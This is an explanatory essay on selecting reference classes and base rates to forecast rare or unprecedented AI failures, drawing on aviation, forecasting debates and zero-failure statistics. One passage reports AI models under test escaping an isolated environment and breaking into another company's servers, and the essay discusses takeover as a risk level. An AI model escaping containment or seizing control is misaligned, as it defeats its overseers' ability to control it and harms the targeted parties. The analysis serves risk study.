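# Choosing reference classes for unprecedented AI failures

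## Base rates, reference classes and what counts as an AI failure

To estimate how often something will go wrong, forecasters usually start by counting how often similar things went wrong before. They call these similar things a *reference class*, and the share of cases in which the outcome occurred its *base rate*. For example, an insurer prices a young driver's policy using the claims of other young drivers. This is harder to do for artificial intelligence (AI), because several of the most feared failures have never happened, and nobody has settled which past events are similar enough to count.

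For example, how likely is it that an AI accident will kill more than 50 people by the end of 2031?

Commercial aviation is one possible reference class. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists two airliner accidents with more than 50 deaths in 2025. The Air India crash at Ahmedabad killed 260 people, and a midair collision near Washington killed 67. The Jeju Air crash in South Korea killed another 179 in the last days of 2024. If AI systems had accidents as often as airliners do, one with more than 50 deaths would be close to certain within five years.

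Another forecaster might object that aviation is a mature industry with tens of millions of flights a year, and look instead at technologies in their early years. In *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that the first mass-casualty railway accident came 17 years after the first public passenger locomotive, and the first mass-casualty airline accident came 11 years after the first passenger flight. The average wait is 14 years. If the chance is 1 in 14 each year, the chance of at least one such accident in five years is 1 − (13/14)⁵, or about 31 percent. That estimate rests on two cases, and it is on the high side for a question about 50 deaths because the airline crash killed only 12 people.

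A stricter forecaster might count only language models, starting with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Goedecke knew of no mass-casualty accident from them in June 2025, and there had still been no confirmed one in civilian use by late 2026. Taken literally, zero accidents in four years gives a base rate of zero.

The three forecasters all have their facts right, but their answers are near certainty, about 31 percent and nothing because they disagree about what an AI system is similar to. Estimates for worse outcomes also vary widely. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, collects reference classes for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) beyond human ability, including newly dominant species, past inventions and product recalls. Depending on how one interprets and combines them, the estimated chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in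 10,000 to 1 in 6.

### From past cases to a forecast

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method in 1979 to correct overoptimistic planning. They distinguished two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the *inside view* reasons from the details of the case at hand, such as its aims, resources and obstacles. A forecaster taking the *outside view* sets those details aside and looks at what happened in similar cases.

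Kahneman's own example was a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in curriculum development, had given an estimate in that range without thinking about how comparable teams had fared. A colleague then asked about those teams. As best the expert could recall, about 40 percent had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, finished eight years later, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

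Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retold that story and set the procedure out in three steps:

1. Pick a class of past cases, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the cases to be truly comparable.
2. Establish the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Place the new case in that distribution.

In the example of young technologies, the class is railways and airlines, the distribution consists of two waiting times, and the forecast treats language models as a typical member of the class, which is debatable. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), which applied the method to a tram line, describes the final step as asking whether the project is more or less risky than the others in its class. Someone who thinks AI is spreading faster than railways did would adjust the 31 percent upward at this step, and would need to justify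 the size of the adjustment.

Kahneman and Tversky's original version had five steps, including one to assess how predictable the outcome was and one to pull the inside forecast toward the class average. Building the reference class is the step that matters most for AI, but *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) notes that Kahneman and Tversky gave no guideline for it beyond the general rule to use similar cases.

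The method has its best record where close precedents are plentiful. Flyvbjerg studied large transport projects, where costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 percent for roads, with no improvement over 70 years of data. A reference class can correct errors that lean so steadily in one direction, and in 2004 the British government adopted the method for appraising large transport projects. Flyvbjerg argues that it helps most with projects that use well-known technology but are new to the people planning them. A city planning its first tram line, for example, can draw on the records of the many other cities that have built one.

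Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes that lie beyond all historical precedent, and that choosing a class gets harder when the technology is unfamiliar. Both problems apply to AI failures. Planners also know from hundreds of finished projects that the inside view tends to be optimistic, but no comparable record of forecasts and outcomes exists for AI disasters, so nobody can tell from experience which way the inside view errs, or by how much.

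### Counting events, use and harm

A base rate needs a denominator. If the cases are projects, the denominator is the number of projects. If failures can happen at any time during use, it is the *exposure*, meaning the amount of use or time in which a failure could have happened, such as miles, flights or reactor-years. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* cites a count by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, of 51 accidents in about 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million. The number of accidents could rise simply because airlines flew more. The number of reported AI incidents has grown, but the amount of use behind it is mostly unknown, so it is hard to tell whether the rate has risen too.

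The numerator needs just as much care. Aviation is among the best-documented industries in the world, yet counts of its fatal accidents in 2025 range from 3 to 12. The Flight Safety Foundation counted 12, IATA counted 8, *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* from ICAO (the United Nations agency for civil aviation) gives 4, and Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* gives 3. These organizations use different criteria for what to include. The Flight Safety Foundation, for example, includes any model certified for more than 14 passengers, even old piston-engined aircraft that now mostly carry cargo. The accident rate also depends on which airlines are included. IATA (2026) reports 0.72 accidents per million flights for its members and 3.09 for other airlines, a fourfold difference within the same dataset.

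Frequency is then only half of what a decision-maker wants to know. The other half is *severity*, meaning how much harm an event does. Expected harm is the product of the two, and the Flight Safety Foundation's totals, counting people in the air and on the ground, show why neither will do alone:

- 2024: 15 fatal accidents × about 18 deaths each ≈ 271 deaths
- 2025: 12 fatal accidents × about 38 deaths each ≈ 453 deaths

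Fatal accidents fell by a fifth, but deaths rose by two thirds. The average severity for 2025 depends heavily on two crashes, which accounted for more than 77 percent of the deaths on board in IATA's count. Statisticians say a distribution has a *heavy tail* when rare, very large events make up much of the total harm. A short record can then show fairly well how often ordinary accidents happen but still give a poor idea of how much harm to expect.

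For AI, estimates of how often failures happen and how much damage they do often have to come from different sources. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) studies insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own), for which no systematic history of claims exists yet. It uses losses from cyber insurance and other records to check the scale of its assumed damages, but not to estimate how often they occur. This is sensible because the cost of a data breach probably depends more on the data than on whether a person or an agent caused it, whereas the number of breaches caused by people is a poor guide to how many breaches agents will cause.

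Forecasts also depend on how severe a failure the question specifies. In October 2025 the forecasting platform Metaculus showed an 80 percent chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. The figure was 40 percent for at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The 80 percent figure does not answer the question about 50 deaths over the same period, because an expensive software failure that hurt nobody would also count.

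### Five levels of outcome

Any statement about the frequency of "AI failures" therefore needs a stated level of harm. The discussion that follows uses five.

| Level | What it covers | Had it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm | Fraud, false citations, bad advice with minor consequences | Yes, routinely |
| Serious accident | Deaths, injuries or losses below the threshold for a catastrophe | Yes |
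| Loss of control without large harm | An AI system acts outside what its operators authorised, and they do not stop it in time | Yes |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage | No confirmed civilian case from a frontier model |
| Extinction or takeover | The end of humanity, or AI systems gaining lasting control over most of the resources or decisions now in human hands | No |

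Everyday harms are the most common and least dramatic level of AI failure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the examples of a consumer following faulty advice from a model and a model reproducing copyrighted material. Serious accidents began well before language models. Robots, "intelligent" or not, have been killing people for decades, according to Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023). Goedecke adds suicides among users of companion chatbots, which commentators have linked to the chatbots' replies.

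Loss of control is on the list because of what it might lead to, since the episodes so far did less damage than many ordinary accidents. In the best-known case, in July 2026, models under test at OpenAI got out of an isolated environment and broke into another company's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Nobody died. Any forecast based on such an event depends heavily on whether the forecaster counts it as a *near miss*, which could have caused harm but did not, or as a minor failure.

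The threshold for a catastrophe follows Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's law on the most advanced AI models, the text of which is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Unlike the row in the table, the statute counts serious injuries along with deaths, but it covers only harm from a single incident involving a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The statute excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover a lawful American military strike that relied on AI, however many people it killed.

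The threshold of 50 people is arbitrary. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, set it at 100. The lower threshold includes more past events from other industries, which makes base rates easier to estimate. But it also puts an airliner crash and a pandemic in the same category, so the table lists extinction and takeover separately from other catastrophes.

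The number of past AI catastrophes depends on what counts as an "AI failure". In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after faulty sensor readings triggered their automatic flight-control software, killing 189 and 157 people. If that software counts as AI, there have already been two AI catastrophes. Most people don't count it, because it followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data. Robodebt, an Australian scheme from 2016, automated the recovery of welfare debts and wrongly pursued large numbers of people. Goedecke estimates that it led to at least three suicides, and plausibly tens or hundreds. Even at the top of that range, Robodebt would not meet the Californian definition, because it was not a single incident and did not involve a frontier model. It is also debatable whether the failure was the software's or that of the government that relied on it.

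Misuse may also need a different reference class from accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* separates accidents from deliberate attacks because people can't insure against their own crimes, while SB 53 covers both. A reference class of industrial accidents can inform a forecast of AI accidents, but it is of little use for estimating how many people will want to build a weapon with a model's help.

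### What "unprecedented" can mean

People use the word for AI failures in at least three senses, and the evidence available differs with each.

Some outcomes, such as human extinction, have never happened. Freitas-Groff notes that estimates of its probability based on past inventions depend heavily on the *prior*, the probability held before considering the specific evidence, because the record contains no human extinctions to count. Forecasters then have to use substitutes, such as the animal species that died out after humans arrived.

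An outcome may also have happened before, but with a different technology. OpenAI called the break-in of July 2026 "unprecedented", while John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told reporters that people have been creating cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed. Both descriptions are accurate, because a new kind of attacker carried out a familiar kind of attack. Engineers often use precedents from other technologies. Parsons, Rivett and Anderson (2023), in *What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us*, looked to early British railway accidents for lessons about self-driving vehicles. It is hard to say which features of a precedent still apply. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but developers of general-purpose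 AI cannot. They find no consensus on how to model the risk instead.

Finally, an outcome may have happened, but only on a smaller scale. The first fatal crash of a powered aircraft, in 1908, killed one passenger, and the first mass-casualty airline crash killed 12. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife and 583 people died. A complete accident record from 1919 would not have helped anyone predict that number, which depended on how many seats manufacturers later put into an aircraft. The scale of an AI failure similarly depends on how much equipment and money people connect to one system and how many copies of it can make the same mistake at once, neither of which can be learned from a record of bad advice given to one user at a time.

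## What makes a reference class defensible

The forecaster who counted airliner crashes and the one who counted only language models followed the same procedure but produced estimates at opposite extremes. Philosophers call this difficulty the *reference class problem*. Every event belongs to many classes, each class has its own frequency of the outcome, and nothing about the event determines which class to use.

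The English logician John Venn gave an early example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite advice about whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should move there.

An AI agent that helps run an electricity grid raises the same problem because it belongs to several reference classes: industrial control software, language models, technologies in their first decade and substitutes for human operators. These classes have different accident records, and even years of inspecting the agent might not show an engineer which record applies.

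*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that treating a probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid the reference class problem. Hájek finds versions of the problem in all the main theories of probability, not just frequentism. Some theories avoid it, but only by placing so few limits on what people may believe that it is unclear why anyone should act on the resulting numbers. Hájek suggests treating every probability as conditional. There is then no single chance that going to Madeira will help John Smith, only the chance given that Smith is English, the chance given that Smith has tuberculosis, and so on. This clarifies what the numbers mean, but Smith still has to choose which one to use when deciding whether to go.

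Doctors also have to choose a reference class for every patient. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that they treat a patient's probability of an outcome as a credence, or degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should count. Likewise, a forecaster who describes a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe as "just my credence" should still explain the cases or reasoning behind it.

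The reference class problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once. An insurer with a million customers can compare predicted and actual claims for young drivers, city drivers and young city drivers, and correct the predictions for any group where they are off. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently in this setting but cannot solve it for an individual case. Statisticians have devised rules for selecting a class, and courts have ruled on some selections. But whether AI will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2031 is a single question, with no large group of similar forecasts to check the answer against.

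### Reichenbach's rule and the empty class

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its modern form in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), where he proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In Venn's example, that means looking for statistics on English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. Insurers do much the same when they narrow from all drivers to young drivers to young drivers of sports cars, stopping when the next group would be too small to give reliable statistics.

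Reichenbach saw that his rule of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics does not always settle which class to use. There may be good statistics on English people and on people with tuberculosis, but hardly any on English people with tuberculosis, and probability theory offers no way to calculate the figure for the combined group from the other two. Reichenbach advised collecting more cases of the combination. That is reasonable for a disease, but for AI catastrophes it would mean waiting for more of them to happen before we could forecast them better.

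For the worst AI outcomes, the narrowest reference class has no members. The forecaster has to widen the class until it includes some cases, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how. For an AI takeover, one could drop the word "AI" and look at other takeovers, such as conquests and the spread of humans at the expense of other species, where the losers often fared terribly. Or one could drop the word "takeover" and look at everything AI systems have done so far, which includes no takeovers. Although both classes are one step wider than the empty one, the outcome looks common in the first and unheard of in the second.

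### A few similar cases or many dissimilar ones

Widening a reference class brings in more cases, but the added cases are less like the case at hand. An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off.

A hospital is about to introduce an AI agent that orders medication, and its managers want to know the chance of a serious accident in the first year. Ten other hospitals have used a similar agent, and 1,000 have installed ordinary prescribing software. Suppose the true accident rate is 6 percent for agents and 2 percent for ordinary software. An estimate can then go wrong because the past cases are dissimilar, or because there are so few of them that luck dominates. For a class of *n* cases with a true rate of *p*, the typical (root-mean-square) error is:

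√[(*p* − 0.06)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

| Class | Past cases | Error from dissimilar cases | Error from luck | Typical error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar agents | 10 | 0 points | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Ordinary software | 1,000 | 4 points | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

The less similar class, with 1,000 hospitals, gives the better estimate here. The ten hospitals with similar agents will usually have had no accidents or one, which gives an estimate of 0 or 10 percent. The larger class reliably gives about 2 percent, which is too low but typically closer to the true rate. The class of similar agents becomes the better choice once it has about 35 cases.

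More data does not correct for a dissimilar class. The typical error would still be 4 points with a million software installations instead of 1,000. In practice, the managers couldn't calculate this error, because it depends on the difference between agents and ordinary software, which they don't know. Most of the argument over reference classes for AI is about the size of that difference.

### Hanson's outside view

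Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has applied the outside view to AI more persistently than most. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes world output over the past two million years as a series of phases, each with its own steady rate of exponential growth. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson used the switches between phases as a reference class for the arrival of machine intelligence.

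The human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, roughly 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast again. If another transition brought a similar speed-up, the doubling time would fall to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's article puts it at a week to a month, but a week would require a larger speed-up than either of the earlier ones. Hanson thought machines able to do most human mental work were the most likely cause, because human labor is the one thing the whole economy is short of. He grants that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but thinks ignoring them would be foolish too.

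In March 2023 Hanson used the same class to argue that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity. The LessWrong discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* quotes his argument that large parts of the world grew together in the earlier transitions, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. He also expected the next transition to take roughly a decade, which would leave time for ordinary testing to reveal problems with the AI systems.

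One reply in that discussion argued that three past transitions are too few to infer much about the length of a fourth. Another accepted Hanson's three cases but drew the opposite conclusion from them. Modern humans began as perhaps a few thousand people in one part of East Africa, and the other hominids are gone apart from some shared genes. Farming spread from a population of perhaps 100,000 to a million people in Mesopotamia, and very few hunter-gatherers remain. People can agree on the members of a class and still disagree about its base rate, because whether "one tiny part exterminated the rest" is true of these cases depends on how small the part must be and how fast the others must disappear.

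### Yudkowsky's objections and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who debated Hanson at length in 2008, coined the term *reference class tennis* for arguments in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that favors its own conclusion. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes such an argument among three people, one of them a LessWrong commenter known as taw.

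| Player | Reference class | Forecast for self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing much will happen |
| Hanson | Earlier jumps in economic growth | The whole economy will speed up |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the start of human design | Expecting things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly conservative |

Yudkowsky points out that whichever forecast came true, people could say afterwards that AI had resembled the class behind that forecast and differed from the others. The classes would not have helped anyone choose between the forecasts beforehand.

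Yudkowsky's main objection is that AI differs more from the members of these classes than they differ from one another. The outside view has a good record in cases such as student essays, where the next essay is about as similar to the earlier ones as those are to each other. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, just as they had on earlier essays. Agriculture, industry and a machine that redesigns itself are not obviously similar enough to predict one from the others.

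Hanson replied in the comments that every forecast, including Yudkowsky's, relies on abstractions. He said outside-view forecasts tend to use abstractions that stay close to surface features and have proved useful in many settings. Yudkowsky relied on "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson wanted to see how well earlier forecasts using those ideas had done. Yudkowsky answered that they should list the events without their labels and ask how much they reveal about AI. Hanson's demand for a track record is fair, but it also applies to his own approach, which has only three or four growth transitions to draw on.

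Yudkowsky also suspects that people choose a reference class for the answer it gives. When he and Hanson argued about whether aliens would be dangerous, Hanson thought the obvious class was previous contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead plot how contacts have become more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. Without a rule for preferring one class to the other, a forecaster can try classes until one gives the desired answer, then present the result as neutral statistics.

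Defenders of reference classes can point to the forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Political questions in those tournaments also had dozens of possible classes, and participants had no strict rule for choosing among them, yet this does not seem to have ruined their forecasts. That is evidence that good judgment can partly make up for the lack of a rule. But the tournament questions resolved fairly soon, so forecasters could learn which kinds of comparison worked, and nobody has had that feedback on human extinction. Freitas-Groff, who works with many classes at once, has also defended the use of reference classes against the charge of "reference class tennis".

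The third complaint is that people say "outside view" to end a discussion. Hanson called the complaint unfair because he had spent years responding to Yudkowsky's arguments, and Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually did not do this. Another commenter distinguished refusing to hear an argument from predicting that it will be weak. Hanson's later conduct fits the latter. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he names evidence that would change his forecast, such as single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and asks people who expect AI soon for concrete outside-view models of their own.

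Yudkowsky's alternative was to reason about causes and accept vague conclusions, for example that some AI will eventually improve itself very fast. He conceded in *The Weak Inside View* (2008) that this leads to deadlock with someone who prefers to extend a graph. A later critic pointed out that refusing all comparisons still puts AI in a reference class, that of things people predict best by ignoring similar cases. Kahneman's curriculum team ignored similar cases when forecasting its own project and was wrong by years.

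### Reference classes and looser comparisons

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks the term "outside view" has done damage. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists things that people do under that name: extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and dismissing a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo's impression was that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. The research on planning and forecasting tested reference classes, so calling the other practices "outside view" gave them credibility they had not earned. Kokotajlo therefore asks people to stop using the term and to name their method instead.

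A reviewer on LessWrong objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and that this is no reason to give them up. The reviewer added that the slogan had tended to make conversations worse. Another reader found the distinction useful because one category covers methods for finding patterns and the other covers methods for finding mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by the stronger version. Both sides had only personal experience to go on, and the 20 percent figure comes from memories of conversations, not a count.

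Kokotajlo distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which can have smaller samples and weaker similarity. By that definition, the two waiting times for railway and airline disasters are an analogy, and so are Hanson's growth transitions. Analogies can still suggest what might go wrong, but the evidence that reference classes improve forecasts comes from cases like Flyvbjerg's hundreds of transport projects and doesn't apply to a class of two.

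### Whether any number should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to such estimates in academic work or private decisions. But they say a government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts, which requires an estimate whose basis a skeptic could accept.

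Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible bases for a forecast, one of which is past cases. The quality of such a forecast depends on how similar the process behind the past cases is to the process behind the new one, and they arrange examples along a spectrum. Coin tosses are at the reliable end. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on the dataset, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are much harder to forecast. Tetlock observed that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Extinction from AI is harder still. Forecasters have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's view none of these is evidence of whether people will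 build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another possible basis is a trusted model. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often larger ones occur. No comparable relationship between severity and frequency exists for AI failures.

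The last is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts for the standard logarithmic score to show reliably which was better. Giving both the same questions would cut the number to roughly 100,000, because luck would affect both scores alike, but nobody has a record that long.

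This is a strong argument against treating any single estimate of extinction risk as established. It is a weaker argument that no reference class exists, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the difference is one of degree and that no class is ever clearly correct. If so, the distance between AI and its nearest precedents is a reason to give a very wide range of estimates, and a policymaker might reasonably ask whether even the low end justifies some precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that the ends of the range are guesses too. Their argument is also about extinction, whereas serious AI accidents and losses of control have already happened, so a forecaster can at least start from AI cases when estimating those risks.

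### The charge that "AI is different" explains away every base rate

Skeptics complain that people worried about AI reject comparisons too easily. One critic argued in 2026 that their case depends on the premise "AI is different", which they use to dismiss any base rate they don't like. According to the critic, if earlier technologies did not end the world, they say superintelligence is outside that sample, and if a practical bottleneck slowed those technologies down, they say enough intelligence will find a way around it. Because nobody has specified the future system in detail, they can always claim it differs from a precedent in whatever way suits their argument. No observation could count against a premise used like this, and the critic thinks this is why people who share the same facts give probabilities as far apart as 1 percent and 50 percent.

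One respondent argued that some differences are real. Electricity, television and telephones did not automate all mental work, but nobody had a clear account of how they could. There is a much clearer account of how AI could, so their record is weak evidence about whether AI will. The same respondent thought past technologies were a good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy. That seems right, and it suggests a fairer way to use the premise that AI is different. Anyone who relies on it should name the difference, say which part of the forecast it changes, and keep to that answer when considering other reference classes.

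The critic and Yudkowsky describe the same fault from opposite sides. When both sides are free to choose after seeing where the argument is going, one can always find another reference class and the other can always find another difference.

### Five tests

A forecaster can use the objections above to test a proposed class. A class that fails one of these tests can still be useful, but in fewer ways.

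| Test | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| The rule for membership came before anyone looked at the outcomes | The base rate may simply reflect what the person choosing already believed |
| The class includes successes as well as failures | The cases can show that a failure is possible, but not how often to expect it |
| The exposure is known | The number of failures cannot be converted into a rate |
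| The past cases share a causal mechanism with the AI case | The rate may be accurate for the past and irrelevant to AI |
| The conclusion survives small changes to the boundary | The forecast should be a range, not a single figure |

The railway and airline class, which gave a 31 percent chance of a mass-casualty AI accident in five years, shows how they work.

A reference class is easier to defend if its members were chosen before their outcomes were known. A class that includes railways and airlines does badly here, since anyone who picks them today already knows that both had disasters. This is hard to avoid with well-known history. The best available substitute is a list that somebody else drew up for another purpose, or a written rule, such as "every technology that reached a tenth of households within 20 years", that the forecaster applies even when the results are inconvenient.

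Leaving out technologies that never had a mass-casualty accident distorts the estimate most. Both technologies in the class had one, and the original estimate comes from those two accidents in 28 years of waiting. If a forecaster added two technologies that each went 100 years without such an accident, there would be two accidents in 228 years, and the five-year chance would fall from 31 percent to about 4 percent.

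The exposure is also poorly known. The class counts calendar years, but a year of early rail travel on a few short lines involved far less use than a year of a popular language model. A forecaster needs the number of journeys and a comparable count for AI, and it isn't obvious how to count a conversation or an agent's task. Exposure matters less for questions about severity. An insurer can learn what a data breach costs without knowing how many systems ran safely that year.

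Train and airliner accidents kill many people at once because each vehicle carries many people. This mechanism has a rough parallel in an AI agent that controls a power grid, but not in a chatbot advising one user, so these accidents are a more relevant reference class for some uses of AI than for others. Judging that relevance requires knowledge of how AI systems fail, so even an outside-view forecast needs some inside view to choose its cases.

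The estimate depends heavily on the decision to leave out safer technologies. Including the airlines or the railways matters less, since dropping the airlines lowers the estimate from 31 percent to 26 and dropping the railways raises it to 38.

Hanson's growth transitions are a much more fragile reference class for predicting timing, because the answer depends on which eras are counted. By 2008 the industrial economy had doubled ten times, compared with nine doublings in the hunting era and seven in the farming era, which made the next transition look overdue. IEEE Spectrum's article also considers an earlier era in which animal brains grew, with 16 doublings, and using that era moves the date to around 2075. Others would add the evolution of multicellular life, or the internet. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) recommends speaking of "an outside view" instead of "the outside view",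 and using several. Here that would mean reporting both estimates, along with the eras used for each.

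## Estimating frequency and severity from few or no past events

Even a well-chosen reference class for AI failures may contain few events or none. Statisticians have standard formulas for both cases, many of which come from medicine and insurance. The formulas are short, but it is hard to know how much of the answer comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

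Suppose an AI agent has completed 10 tasks without a serious error. Its observed failure rate is zero, but few people would conclude that it cannot fail, so we need another way to estimate the rate.

Under an 18th-century rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an agent that has succeeded at all *n* of its tasks has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of failing the next one. The rule starts from a prior in which every failure rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely, so the unknown rate can be pictured as a random point on a line from 0 to 1. Each task adds another random point, and the task fails if its point lands below the rate. All *n* tasks succeed only if the rate is the lowest of the *n* + 1 points, which has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1) because each point is equally likely to be the lowest. By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + 1 successes in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing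 the second chance by the first gives the chance that an agent with *n* successes will succeed again, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and leaves 1/(*n* + 2) for a failure.

The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with more weight on rates near 0 and near 100 percent. It is attractive because it gives the same results whether one writes the rate as a probability or as odds. It works as if the agent started with half a failure and half a success on its record, so the estimated failure rate after *n* successes and no failures is 0.5/(*n* + 1).

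A safety engineer may prefer an upper bound on the failure rate to a best guess. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of *n* clean trials would be less than 5 percent.

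| Method | After 10 clean trials | After 100 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Prior worth one failure in 1,000 trials, 1/(*n* + 1,000) | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Jeffreys, 0.5/(*n* + 1) | 4.5% | 0.50% |
| Laplace, 1/(*n* + 2) | 8.3% | 0.98% |
| 95% upper bound, exact | 25.9% | 2.95% |
| 95% upper bound, 3/*n* | 30% | 3% |

The top row is for someone who already had good reason to think failures were rare. Ten clean trials barely change that person's estimate, while Laplace's rule gives a figure more than 80 times higher from the same data. After 10,000 clean trials, the two estimates would be nearly equal, at about 0.009 and 0.010 percent.

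A medical example shows how much an estimate can depend on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback 2002) considers a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, when the old agent caused them in 0.15 percent of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, which makes the new agent look potentially far worse than the old one. The paper instead uses a prior centered on the old agent's rate, and its estimate falls to 0.022 percent, about a seventh of that rate. But even at the old agent's rate, there would have been a 78 percent chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. The trial therefore gives little evidence of a difference between the two agents, and most of the sevenfold improvement comes from the shape of the prior.

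Using the upper bound is not always cautious either. The newborn daughter of one of the three authors tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had tested negative. Using the upper bound on the false-alarm rate gave a less than 2 percent chance that she was ill, while the authors' best estimate of the rate gave 5.3 percent. Someone who overestimates the false-alarm rate of a system that monitors AI agents would make the same mistake and might ignore a real alarm.

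Demonstrating a very low failure rate requires a very long record without failures. An engineer needs 299 trials without a failure to bound the rate below 1 percent, and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1 percent. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the aviation industry's limit of one failure per billion hours for critical functions such as flight control. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this limit would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single system.

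These bounds also assume that the trials are independent and that somebody would have noticed a failure. A thousand slight variations on one prompt are not independent trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers told that a drug had "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

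### What counts as a trial

An AI agent's tasks are easy to count, but a record of years without an accident does not divide naturally into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial, and Laplace's rule gives a 33 percent chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48 percent. The estimates differ because the rule assumes a 50 percent prior chance of an earthquake per trial, whether a trial lasts a year or a decade.

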